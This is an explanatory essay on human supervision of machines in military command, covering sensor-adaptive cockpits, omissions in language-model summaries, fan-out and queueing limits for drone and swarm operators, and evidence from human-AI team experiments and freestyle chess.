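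The British module added other evidence, such as which controls the pilot was using and what the aircraft was doing. In one of Taylor and colleagues' examples, a pilot is bent over a digital map while the aircraft accelerates nose-down. Because of how the inner ear senses motion, this can feel like level flight. The aircraft's attitude, the activity on the map and the brain signals together suggest that the pilot won't notice the ground coming up and is too busy looking at the map to take in another visual warning.

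DARPA's Augmented Cognition programme tested in 2002 whether such measurements worked. About eight people played a naval air-defence game, completing nearly 30 runs in total. They had to identify aircraft approaching a convoy, warn the threatening ones and shoot those that kept coming. The researchers checked how closely each sensor reading followed the number of aircraft in a wave, and whether this pattern was similar for everyone. Kollmorgen and colleagues conclude that the sensors could detect changes in brain state as they happened.

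A correlation between the brain sensor's readings and the number of aircraft is a necessary first step, but the game's software already had that number. The sensor would be useful if it could show that one officer is coping with 12 aircraft and another is not, and the correlation does not establish whether it can.

In the second phase, four industry teams built complete systems that changed the display in response to the readings. After experiments in late 2004, they reported these gains:

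| Operator | Measure | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk missile controller | Working memory | 642% |
| Infantry soldier | Attention | 380% |
| Operator of uncrewed aircraft | Executive function (overall processing capacity) | 241% |
| Armoured vehicle driver | Information taken in by ear | 108% |
| Armoured vehicle driver | Information taken in by eye | 72% |

Kollmorgen and colleagues repeat these figures from a summary report for DARPA without saying what the tests were, how people scored without the system, or how many took part. Two of the paper's authors were programme managers at DARPA, which funded the work. The figures are best treated as unverified claims by the developers.

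The first figure, an increase of 642%, probably describes the score on some task that strains working memory. It cannot describe working memory capacity itself, because people hold about four items in mind at once and the increase would take that to nearly 30. If overloaded operators answered 5 questions out of 50 correctly and the new display raised that to 37, the increase would be 640%, in large part because their starting score was so low.

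Kollmorgen and colleagues did not yet know whether the changes to the display worked best when a sensor triggered them or when they stayed on all the time. If a clearer display helps just as much when it is always on, a headquarters can have the benefit without putting electrodes on anyone. Testing this would require three groups: one with the ordinary display, one with the improved display throughout, and one whose display changes with the sensor readings.

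### From symbols to written summaries

A headquarters receives much of its information as text and speech, which a filter for map symbols can't handle. DARPA worked on this problem in a sister programme to the Pilot's Associate. From 1986, officers at the US Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor tested planning software that ran on the same data as the real operations room. They could question it in naval English, using a vocabulary of almost 5,000 words. According to the Good Science Project history, by 1987 the software could finish in 90 minutes jobs that had taken 15 hours, but the history gives no comparable figure for the quality of the work. The fleet put the first of the programs into use for monitoring ships.

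Language models do the same job without requiring a fixed vocabulary. A commander can avoid a great deal of reading by asking one to summarize the night's reports in a page, or by asking in ordinary words what has changed in the north.

It is also harder for the commander to know what a model's summary has left out. The helicopter software removed symbols by type, and the pilots rated it as almost always predictable. A trained crew could learn that route lines disappear during an attack and remember that the route was still there. A summary doesn't omit reports by fixed types, so the model may keep a report about fuel in one summary and drop a similar one from the next because the surrounding reports are different. It can also drop part of a report and change its meaning. For example, "Possible radar activity, unconfirmed" might become "radar active".

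Links from each sentence of a summary to the original report let an officer check what the summary contains, but they don't help her find a report it left out. Asking questions helps more, provided the officer has a reason to ask. In the launcher example, the major could have asked whether any radar north of the town was on, but she would have done so only if she already suspected that one was.

Testing a summary for omissions therefore needs a different method from checking it for false statements. The tester can plant a few decisive reports among a hundred routine ones, have the model summarise the set many times, and count how often each decisive report appears with its qualifications intact. A second group of officers should then work from the full set for comparison, because a summary that loses one report in 20 may still be better than a tired officer's skim of the originals.

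### A faster way out of the head

Brain–computer interfaces are meant to let a person give orders faster. They are supposed to carry a message, whereas the sensors in the Cognitive Cockpit only classified a pilot's state, for example as overloaded or drowsy. DARPA's Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme aimed to develop interfaces that able-bodied troops could use without surgery.

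In the launcher example, typing the correction about the radar took about seven seconds of a 13-minute decision, so an interface that sent it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time.

A perfect output channel would matter more to someone whose hands and voice are both busy, such as a pilot in a turning fight, or to someone who cannot move or speak. For a commander reviewing a plan, it would speed up a step that is already quick. Stimulating the brain to send information the other way could replace a screen, but the commander would still have to understand the information.

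### Ninety-nine reports out of a hundred

Suppose that 100 reports of 60 words each reach a headquarters in an hour. At the ordinary reading speed of 238 words a minute, a major there needs about 25 minutes to read them all. If a filter removes 99 and shows her one, she can read it in 15 seconds.

She needed two of the 100 reports, one giving the launcher's position and one showing that the radar was back on. The filter kept the first but removed the second, so it lost half of what she needed even though it handled 99 of the 100 reports correctly.

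The report about the launcher on her screen is accurate, and it matches the drone video. Even a careful check of everything she can see would not expose the mistake, so this problem is separate from people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

She could read some of the removed reports. Reading 20 at random takes five minutes and gives her about a one-in-five chance of finding the radar. For a nine-in-ten chance she has to read about 90, which takes more than 22 minutes, nearly all the time the filter saved. Sampling works better afterwards. An analyst who reads a sample of removed reports every day can estimate how often the filter removes something important, and the headquarters can adjust the filter before the next operation.

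The helicopter trial has the same limitation. The pilots said the software "frequently" gave them the right information at the right time. They could judge what they saw and notice some gaps, but a pilot who never learned of a threat had no reason to rate the software lower for hiding it. Only the people running the simulation, who knew where every threat was, could count those cases.

Even a display that hides nothing can push people towards one choice. In the Wright Laboratory volume, Amalberti and Champigneux compared expert and novice pilots on low-level attack missions. A radar threat forced all of them off their planned route just before the target. The guidance display kept showing the direct heading to the target, which took no account of tactics. The novices followed it, but the experts ignored it for 10 to 30 seconds while they returned to the planned line of attack. They could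 do that because they had their own plan to compare with the display, whereas an officer who has only ever seen the filtered picture has nothing to compare it with.

Commanders often cannot do without a filter. If the launcher will leave in 20 minutes, the major cannot spend 25 reading, so she will miss some reports with or without a filter. With an unfiltered pile, she can see how many reports are left and tell a sergeant to read them. A filter can preserve some of that knowledge by showing what it removed, such as 99 reports, three of them about radars. She can read those three in 45 seconds, but the radar report will be among them only if the software categorized it correctly. It therefore also helps to have someone in the room whose job is to read the raw reports.

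## How many machines one person can supervise

An officer with a good filter can keep up with one stream of reports. If the reports come from drones that also need orders, she has to divide her attention among them, and a drone that needs orders while she is busy with another has to wait. Engineers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can supervise without loss of performance.

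### Neglect time and interaction time

The simplest estimate of fan-out needs two measurements. Neglect time is how long a machine does acceptably well with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long each intervention takes to bring it back up to standard. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use neglect time as their measure of a robot's autonomy. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, describe robots as giving leverage to a person's attention, with more leverage when neglect time is long and interaction time is short:

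fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone flies well for 10 minutes unattended and then needs one minute of the officer's time, the fan-out is 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11. She spends a minute on each drone in turn, and when she gets back to the first, it has been on its own for 10 minutes and needs her again.

This is a best case. The drones are identical and never need her at the same moment, and she notices every problem at once, switches between drones instantly and never rests. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, made the estimate more realistic by adding the time a machine spends waiting for help:

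fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

One minute of waiting reduces the fan-out in the example from 11 to 6 (10 ÷ 2 + 1). Cummings and Mitchell offer this as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a given person could control.

A machine may have to wait because the person supervising it is busy with another machine or hasn't noticed that it needs help. To find out how much each reason matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Nine of the 12 were officers or officer cadets, and none had operated real drones. Each person flew two half-hour missions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

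The drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed the problem. Once the operator had selected a drone, handling its problem took an average of 82 seconds. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, and some let one fly into a threat area without trying to turn it away. Cummings and Mitchell counted time as unnoticed only when the operator was doing nothing else, so the longest delays occurred when operators were free to respond.

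Three volunteers used each of the four versions of the software. The most basic showed the schedule as a table, and the next showed it as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes, and the fourth armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Including the waits cut the estimated fan-out by 36% even with the most automated version, and by up to 67% with the others.

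The version that made suggestions did badly when users had to replan a lot. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones, and some of the computer's suggestions solved one conflict by creating another. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these users were not effectively controlling even the four drones they had. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the versions could easily change in a larger trial. The finding that unnoticed problems caused the longest waits is better supported, because it draws on all 12 participants.

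### What happens in the queue

Utilisation is the share of a person's time taken up by demands from the machines. Delays grow quickly well before it reaches 100%, so a supervisor needs some idle time to respond promptly.

A simple queueing model shows why. If requests arrive at random and each takes the officer one minute on average, the mean delay from a request to its completion is:

mean delay = interaction time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

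| Utilisation | Mean delay, including the one-minute intervention | Mean wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 70% | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 80% | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes | 19 minutes |

Going from 70% to 90% busy gives the officer about 30% more work but triples the average delay, because requests cluster by chance and a busy officer has few free minutes to catch up. Some requests take much longer than average. At 90%, about one in seven takes more than 20 minutes.

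The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most interventions are short and a few are long, and that one officer handles every request in order. It also assumes that she never slows down or makes mistakes under pressure. If she takes urgent requests first, they wait less and the rest wait longer. A mixed fleet may need some very long interventions, which would lengthen the queue. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation of this kind from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which one operator supervises aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles.

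The model also assumes an unlimited supply of machines. In a small group, delays are shorter than in the table because a drone that is already waiting makes no further requests. If the 11 drones in the first example made requests at random, still after 10 minutes on average, the officer would be busy about 84% of the time, and each drone would wait about two minutes before she started on it. With eight drones, she would be busy 66% of the time and the wait would be about one minute.

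Cummings and Mitchell report that in several studies people performed significantly worse once utilisation passed 70%. By that limit, the officer should supervise eight drones, not 11. The threshold comes from studies of people rather than from the formula, so it may differ between tasks. It also does not account for problems the operator fails to notice. In the four-drone experiment, an operator could have low utilisation because she had not seen that anything was wrong.

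### Eight, twelve or sixteen missiles

Some of the evidence for the 70% rule comes from an experiment with cruise missiles. The US Navy was developing a version of the Tomahawk that a controller could send to a new target in flight. Cummings describes a simulation of that job with two screens, one of which showed a map of all the missiles and targets. The controller had to follow the missiles' progress and redirect them as the battle changed.

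Cummings and Guerlain tested 42 Navy personnel, giving each person 8, 12 or 16 missiles to supervise, with about 14 people at each level. New targets appeared every four minutes in the slow version and every two minutes in the fast one. The missiles flew themselves, so each person's job was to choose which missile to send to each new target, while also handling secondary tasks of varying difficulty.

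People supervising 16 missiles did significantly worse on three objective measures of performance than those supervising 8 or 12, and they knew less about what was going on. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, add that the result held at both speeds and that the people with 16 missiles had no spare time. They compare it with studies of air traffic control, in which performance also fell significantly when controllers had more than 16 aircraft.

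The experiment places the limit for this task between 12 and 16 missiles, since nobody was given 13, 14 or 15. The agreement with air traffic control is encouraging but may be partly luck. In both jobs, a person makes occasional high-level decisions for vehicles that otherwise need little supervision. Four drones were too many for some of Cummings and Mitchell's volunteers, who had to manage routes, schedules and weapons for each one.

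### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The largest claim for fan-out comes from DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. In its final field exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, small drones and wheeled robots searched for targets and dealt with simulated bombs and enemy fighters. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that one competing team, led by Raytheon BBN, designed its system for a single operator and up to 250 vehicles. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of that team's operators and firmly concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

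The operator, called the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table, with symbols for the vehicles and anything they had found. The commander could not see the real town. This was an almost pure cockpit arrangement. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the vehicles often lost contact.

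The commander rarely flew a vehicle. A typical order was to survey a building. The software then chose suitable drones nearby, and the drones planned their own routes. Before each exercise, the team wrote a mission plan that the commander could start in stages. One morning, the first stage contained eight orders, each for several vehicles.

The swarm commander could supervise far more machines than the 16 missiles by dealing mostly with groups. The fan-out formula assumes that each machine needs the operator's attention separately, but 96 vehicles in eight groups of 12 are eight things to supervise, as long as each group behaves as one.

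Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise around them. Every five seconds, software combined the readings into a workload score, with 60 or more counting as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores (about 3%) reached that level. No score was low enough to count as underload.

Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues filled in the visual part of the score with an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Visual overload would therefore not have raised a commander's score, though one of the two ranked vision as the largest part of the job. Stress probably inflated other parts of the score by raising the commanders' heart and breathing rates.

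The figure of 100 also needs qualifying, because on the main days of data collection one commander had between 81 and 93 real vehicles available, and the total passed 100 only with simulated ones. The shift with 140 real vehicles had two commanders, who split the town between them. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and passed on radio messages. A rival team divided the work further. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists five roles on that team, including a commander who made the plans and an operator who directed the swarm.

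The scores were worse when things went wrong. On the day distinguished visitors came to watch, the commander tried to move every vehicle at once, and many blocked each other. During those 35 minutes, 16% of the scores indicated overload, compared with 5% during the rest of the shift. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It happened the next day, while the team was restarting a failing system with only 30 simulated vehicles.

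In both cases the commander was sorting out problems that the software had not solved. One of the two commanders recalled being "red lined" when he could not trust the system to choose vehicles and had to pick them himself. Some vehicles were simulated and some were real, and launching a real one by mistake could have injured the safety crew. He was then back to supervising vehicles one at a time instead of in groups.

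Adams and colleagues showed that a well-trained person can direct a very large group of robots for hours without constant overload. They did not compare the swarm's results with those of a smaller swarm or a larger staff, so it is unclear whether using one commander was the best way to run it. The robots found their targets by reading printed tags, which are far easier to recognise than a person with a weapon. More false alarms would probably mean more work for the commander.

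### When the number changes

The number of drones a person supervises can change during a mission, as drones crash, run out of power or arrive from another unit. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the supervisor in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate how much effort the task took.

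Changes of two or four drones from one clip to the next had no clear effect on accuracy. When the number rose by eight or more, people were less accurate than they were at the same number without a jump. When it fell by that much, they were slightly more accurate. Their sense of effort also depended on the previous clip. Twelve drones tended to feel harder after 14 than after 10, but this effect disappeared when the change was large.

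The effects were modest, and software could do the job of spotting a missing drone. Still, the results suggest that a commander who takes over a colleague's drones may do better to receive them a few at a time. They also show why a single figure for fan-out can be misleading, since a person who can supervise 16 drones all morning may struggle when the number has just risen from eight to 16.

### Fighter pilots and uncrewed wingmen

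The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to supervise drones while flying their own aircraft. The drones, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft, are meant to accompany crewed fighters and carry sensors or weapons. The pilot is supposed to give them tasks and let them fly themselves, as in Paul Kaminski's idea of a six-knob control.

The missile controllers and swarm commanders had no aircraft of their own to fly, so their numbers don't carry over to a pilot. Suppose that flying and fighting in her own aircraft takes half of a pilot's time. To stay below 70% utilisation, she has 20% left for drones. A drone that needs one minute after every 10 unattended takes up one minute in 11, or about 9%, so she can supervise two. If the drones need her only after 30 minutes, she can supervise six. In a fight where they need her after four minutes, she can supervise one. (The times are invented, and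 the 70% rule comes from people at desks.)

By the same calculation, a second crew member with no other duties could supervise seven of the 10-minute drones. That would be an argument for two-seat fighters, or for having a battle manager elsewhere supervise the drones if the radio link survives jamming.

Wingmen also break an assumption of the queueing model. Drones searching different parts of a town run into trouble at different times, but four wingmen flying together meet the same enemy at the same time. If each then needs a minute of the pilot's attention, the last one waits three minutes. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 30 kilometres a minute would cover 90 kilometres in that time.

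Knobs or a touchscreen can cut the time it takes to give an order to a few seconds. At five seconds an order and 10 minutes of neglect time, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 121. That figure is implausibly high because the five seconds leave out the time needed to decide on the order. Before choosing Kaminski's scan-and-fire setting, for example, a pilot needs to find out whether a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder might be in the sector, which takes much longer than five seconds.

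For the same reason, a flight in which one pilot directs two drones can show that the radio and controls work, but not that two is a manageable number. A test of fan-out would give the same pilots one, two, four and six drones, have them fight in their own aircraft at the same time, and count late or wrong orders. Some drones would also have to fail during the test, because a drone that does everything right needs almost no attention from the pilot.

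### More autonomy, less awareness

In the basic formula, greater autonomy always helps. If better software raises the drone's neglect time from 10 minutes to 30, the officer's fan-out rises from 11 to 31.

She also looks at each drone a third as often. When she has to intervene, she must first work out where the drone is, what it has done and why it has stopped. If that takes three minutes on top of the one-minute intervention, her fan-out is 30 ÷ 4 + 1, or about eight, which is fewer than before the improvement. She gains only if she can catch up in less than two minutes.

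Cummings and Mitchell call this catching up "cognitive reorientation". They could not measure it separately because their software recorded when a person selected a drone but not when the person understood the problem. It is probably the least well measured part of fan-out and, for very autonomous machines, one of the most important.

How often the officer checks a drone also depends on how much she trusts it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can actually manage alone and how long the person thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the new model did better. If a drone can manage for 10 minutes but the officer checks it every 4 minutes, her fan-out is 5 instead of 11. If she thinks it can manage for 20 minutes, she may take on 21 drones, and each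 will perform badly about half the time without her knowing.

A display that sums up each machine in a symbol saves time but makes it harder to judge whether to trust the machine. Cummings and colleagues describe early results with military personnel who used two displays to assign missiles to missions. The detailed display gave them too much work. With the graphical display, in which the computer had already narrowed down the options, they felt they could not fully understand the problem.

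Machines can alert their supervisor to faults they detect, such as a dead engine, which shortens the delay in dealing with them. But a navigation system that drifts slowly off course may raise no alarm, and the drone will keep reporting that it is in the right place. An officer who supervises 30 drones and responds to alerts first will reach the drifting drone last.

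## When a team beats its better member

An officer who steps in may correct a machine's mistake or overrule the machine when it was right. Whether the two do better than the machine alone depends on how often she does each and how often the machine was right.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose a machine proposes an answer to each of many problems, and a person then accepts or changes it. Three probabilities determine the team's accuracy:

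- a, the chance that the machine's answer is right
- d, the chance that the person repairs a wrong answer
- f, the chance that the person spoils a right one

The team can reach a right answer in two ways. Either the machine was right and the person left its answer alone, which has probability a(1 − f), or the machine was wrong and the person repaired it, which has probability (1 − a)d. Together:

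team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

The machine alone scores a, so the team does better only if the repairs, (1 − a)d, outnumber the spoiled answers, af. Rearranged, the condition is:

d ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a)

If the machine is right 70% of the time, the person must be more than 2.3 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If it is right 97% of the time, the person must be more than 32 times as likely, because they see 32 right answers for every wrong one.

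| Machine's accuracy | Ratio of d to f needed | Highest f the team can afford if the person repairs every wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 25% |
| 90% | 9 | 11% |
| 97% | 32 | 3.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% |

The invented planners from the first section scored 75 with a machine that scores 80 alone. They might have spoiled 8 of its 80 good plans and repaired 3 of its 20 bad ones. If so, they were 1.5 times as likely to repair a bad plan as to spoil a good one, but they needed to be 4 times as likely just to match the machine alone. If they had spoiled only two good plans, the team would have scored 81 without anyone getting better at finding mistakes.

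When the person is better than the machine, the team has to outperform the person working alone, which is harder than outperforming the machine.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but in war they are rarely equally bad. Suppose letting a bad strike plan through is ten times as bad as spoiling a good one, because the first hits a clinic and the second lets a launcher escape. The ratio needed at 97% then falls from 32 to 3.2, and an officer whose changes lower the team's accuracy could still be worth having. Her change can also be the worse error, if she overrules a correct warning about the clinic.

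### Different mistakes, and telling them apart

A person can correct more of a machine's mistakes when the two tend to fail on different problems. In the hypothetical example, the machine solves 80 of 100 problems and the planners, working alone, solve 60. If their failures are independent, the planners can solve 12 of the 20 problems the machine gets wrong, so a team that always chose the correct answer when either member had it would solve 92.

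*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives exact conditions on how far a person's and a model's errors may overlap if the team is to beat its better member, and finds that these conditions can be surprisingly strict. Current models did not meet them on a range of real-world forecasting tests. Prompts designed to make a model's errors differ from people's had little effect, and the paper suggests that developers may have to address the problem during training.

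In a headquarters, the most obvious reason a person and a machine make different mistakes is that they have different information, such as the telephone call about the northern radar in the launcher example. If a cockpit hides the raw reports, the person is likely to be wrong in the same cases as the machine, which lowers d.

The person also has to know which answers to change. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) examined this problem in chess by pairing Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, a far stronger program that learned by playing itself. For each position, a selector decided which program should move. A selector that always chose well would have gained a lot from the weaker program, but one built on expert chess knowledge found only a small part of that gain, and adding more expertise soon stopped helping. A network trained by trial and error, without chess expertise,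 did better than the expert-based selector. These simulations show how hard the choice is, but no human played in them, so they don't show how well a real team would choose.

A strong machine can make the choice even harder. War on the Rocks describes how the chess program AlphaZero gives up pieces early for a long-term advantage, sometimes with no immediate gain. An officer reviewing such a plan would see the loss at once but might never see the reason for it, and would spoil a good plan by removing the loss.

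### What the experiments found

The largest body of evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the machine alone and the two together.

They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples. Teams did worse than whichever member did better alone, with an average g of −0.23, equivalent to losing 2.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. They did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64.

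| Experiments included | Team compared with its better member (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Person stronger than machine | +0.46 |
| Machine stronger than person | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between creating and choosing was statistically significant. Whether the person or the machine was stronger made the largest difference. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at deciding when to trust the machine.

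One set of experiments they describe shows this clearly, because the machine had the same accuracy in each task:

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For a machine that is right 73% of the time, the break-even ratio is 2.7. To reach 90%, the bird classifiers must have repaired at least 63% of the machine's wrong answers, and they were at least seven times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The people judging hotel reviews, who did little better than chance on their own, fell short of the break-even ratio. If they repaired a quarter of the machine's errors, they spoiled about 15% of its right answers. Researchers can't calculate the exact values of d and f from the published scores. They have to record what the machine proposed and what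 the person did with it in each case.

Part of the average loss may come from comparing the team with whichever member scored higher. Every measured score contains some chance error, so the higher of the two tends to set the standard slightly too high. The effect is greatest when person and machine are about equally good, so it probably explains little of the loss in experiments where the machine was much better.

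Most of these experiments used older AI, such as programs that sort images or predict outcomes. There was some reason to hope that newer systems would make better partners. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when it counted only studies from 2022 and 2023.

That hope has not held up so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analyzed 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, and covered only generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of their better member by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced that shortfall to 0.20.

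The comparison with the better member uses only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the machine alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A model from another developer agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. The same three people ran both analyses with similar methods, so the second is an update and only partly independent confirmation.

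In the 2026 results, generative AI was well ahead of people at choosing but about level with them at creating. Teams may therefore have looked better at creative work partly because the AI had less of a lead there. In a military command, the staff creates courses of action and the commander chooses one. On this evidence, the person is more likely to help with the drafting than with the final choice.

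Dividing the task may help more than having both members do all of it. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts to person and machine in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, teams with some division of labour did better relative to their stronger member than teams without it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because they examined many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments differed in other ways. The formula suggests why division might work. If the machine calculates fuel and timings while the major sets the limits on harm, she has no occasion to replace a correct fuel calculation with a wrong one.

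Explanations from the AI are a less certain remedy. In the older experiments, they made no significant difference to how teams compared with people alone or the AI alone. In the newer ones, teams gained more over people alone when the AI gave explanations, but this does not show that they came closer to beating the AI alone.

All these averages hide large differences between experiments. The participants in the 2024 set included doctors, students and online crowdworkers, so the figures are weak evidence about a trained staff planning a strike.

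### How the amateurs won

At León in 1998, Kasparov and Topalov both used an engine, so their drawn match couldn't show whether either man and his engine were stronger than the engine alone. The freestyle tournament of 2005 was a better test because anyone could enter, including engines playing alone.

Two powerful Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, failed to reach the quarter-finals of the 2005 PAL-CSS Freestyle chess tournament (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). When four entrants remained, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the world's strongest chess player was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won the final 2½–1½ against a team led by the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov.

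According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), some of ZackS's opponents had ratings 1,000 points higher. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated that far below an opponent would score about three points in 1,000 unaided games, on average.

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each man analysed different lines on his own machine, and when one found something strong, they compared it across two engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had studied how each engine misevaluated certain kinds of position. In the third game of the final, almost every engine recommended a quiet pawn move at move 23, but the winners moved their queen because it made Dobrov misplace his own queen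 before he could advance in the centre.

Much of their advantage came from preparation before the game. Stephen had tested that game's opening in hundreds of engine games, and at move 16 he played an idea he had found in a correspondence game. By then the pair had gained two minutes on their clock, while Dobrov had used about six. Each side had 60 minutes plus 15 seconds for every move, and the winners named this "rather short time control" as a weakness. They couldn't always finish their analysis in very complex positions, and they nearly lost an earlier match for that reason.

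Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Human, Strong Force*, use the tournament to argue for similar teams in the military, following Kasparov's view that a good process can make up for a weak human player. The winners' account gives that view limited support, but it was only one tournament, and an entry under the same team name came 54th of 112 two years later.

### The engines catch up

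The organisers held eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008. In the second, in spring 2006, they used a faster time control, and four of the eight finalists were engines playing alone. They then lengthened the games to give the human players more time to analyse.

The extra time helped less than the organisers may have hoped. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports on the sixth event, again played with 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. An engine running unaided on 32 processors won the qualifying round. About half of the 112 entrants let their engines play automatically, and so did five of the ten finalists. Engines alone were therefore about as likely to reach the final as teams, though the comparison is rough because entrants used unequal computers. None of the grandmasters qualified. The organisers planned to lengthen the games again, to 90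 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, because players thought this would give people a better chance.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a statistical study, used a later engine to judge the moves from these events. It compared 850 performances by freestyle entrants with 849 by computers in 2005–2008. Freestyle entrants chose the judging engine's preferred move more often, and took 85 of the top 100 places on that measure. Their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers' errors.

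Two biases may have affected that mixed result. The computers with the smallest errors came from matches with much longer games, so they had more time to calculate. And an engine used to judge moves counts a human improvement as a mistake if its own analysis misses the move's value. The study gives some support to the claim that freestyle teams were the best players of those years, but doesn't settle it.

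### Seconds a game or seconds a move

Scharre warns in a footnote that a player with 30 to 60 seconds a move adds nothing to the computer. This has become a standard warning in military writing about centaurs, and Modern War Institute repeats it with the same time range.

The observation probably goes back to a blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen, which *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013) quotes. Cowen wrote that people had for some time added no value at "thirty or sixty seconds a game", which is much faster than thirty or sixty seconds a move. In a 40-move game, 60 seconds a game gives a player one and a half seconds a move, while 60 seconds a move gives the player 40 minutes in total. Because the numbers match, someone likely changed "a game" to "a move" along the way, though the wording is the only evidence for that.

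Cowen's own figures came from a discussion on a forum for users of the Rybka engine, where people disagreed. Some thought teams no longer had an advantage in 90-minute games but still had one when players got a day for each move. Cowen wrote that around 2008 the best teams had been ahead in 90-minute games too.

| Time allowed | Average per move in a 40-move game | Evidence on what people added |
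|---|---|---|
| 30–60 seconds a game | 0.75–1.5 seconds | Nothing "for some time" by 2013, according to Cowen |
| 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move | 105 seconds | Amateur team won in 2005; half of the finalists were engines alone in 2007 |
| 90 minutes a game | 135 seconds | Teams ahead around 2008; in doubt by 2013 |
| One day a move | One day | Teams still ahead in 2013, according to forum users |

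The military version may have been true by accident, because if people could no longer help at 135 seconds a move in 2013, they could hardly have helped at 60. But the figure doesn't come from an experiment, and it describes the engines of that time, so it would be a mistake to treat a minute as a measured threshold below which commanders should hand over to a machine.

### Years to think

Correspondence players have days for each move and may use engines, so their games are the best remaining test of what a person can add when time is plentiful. The spread in their results has almost disappeared. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by a long-time player. In the 32nd, only the last-placed finisher won or lost more than two games, as a player noted in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd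 World Correspondence Chess Champion*.

The 33rd final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and 10 wins. All 10 wins followed the sudden death of one player, the former champion Dronov. Ten people shared the title.

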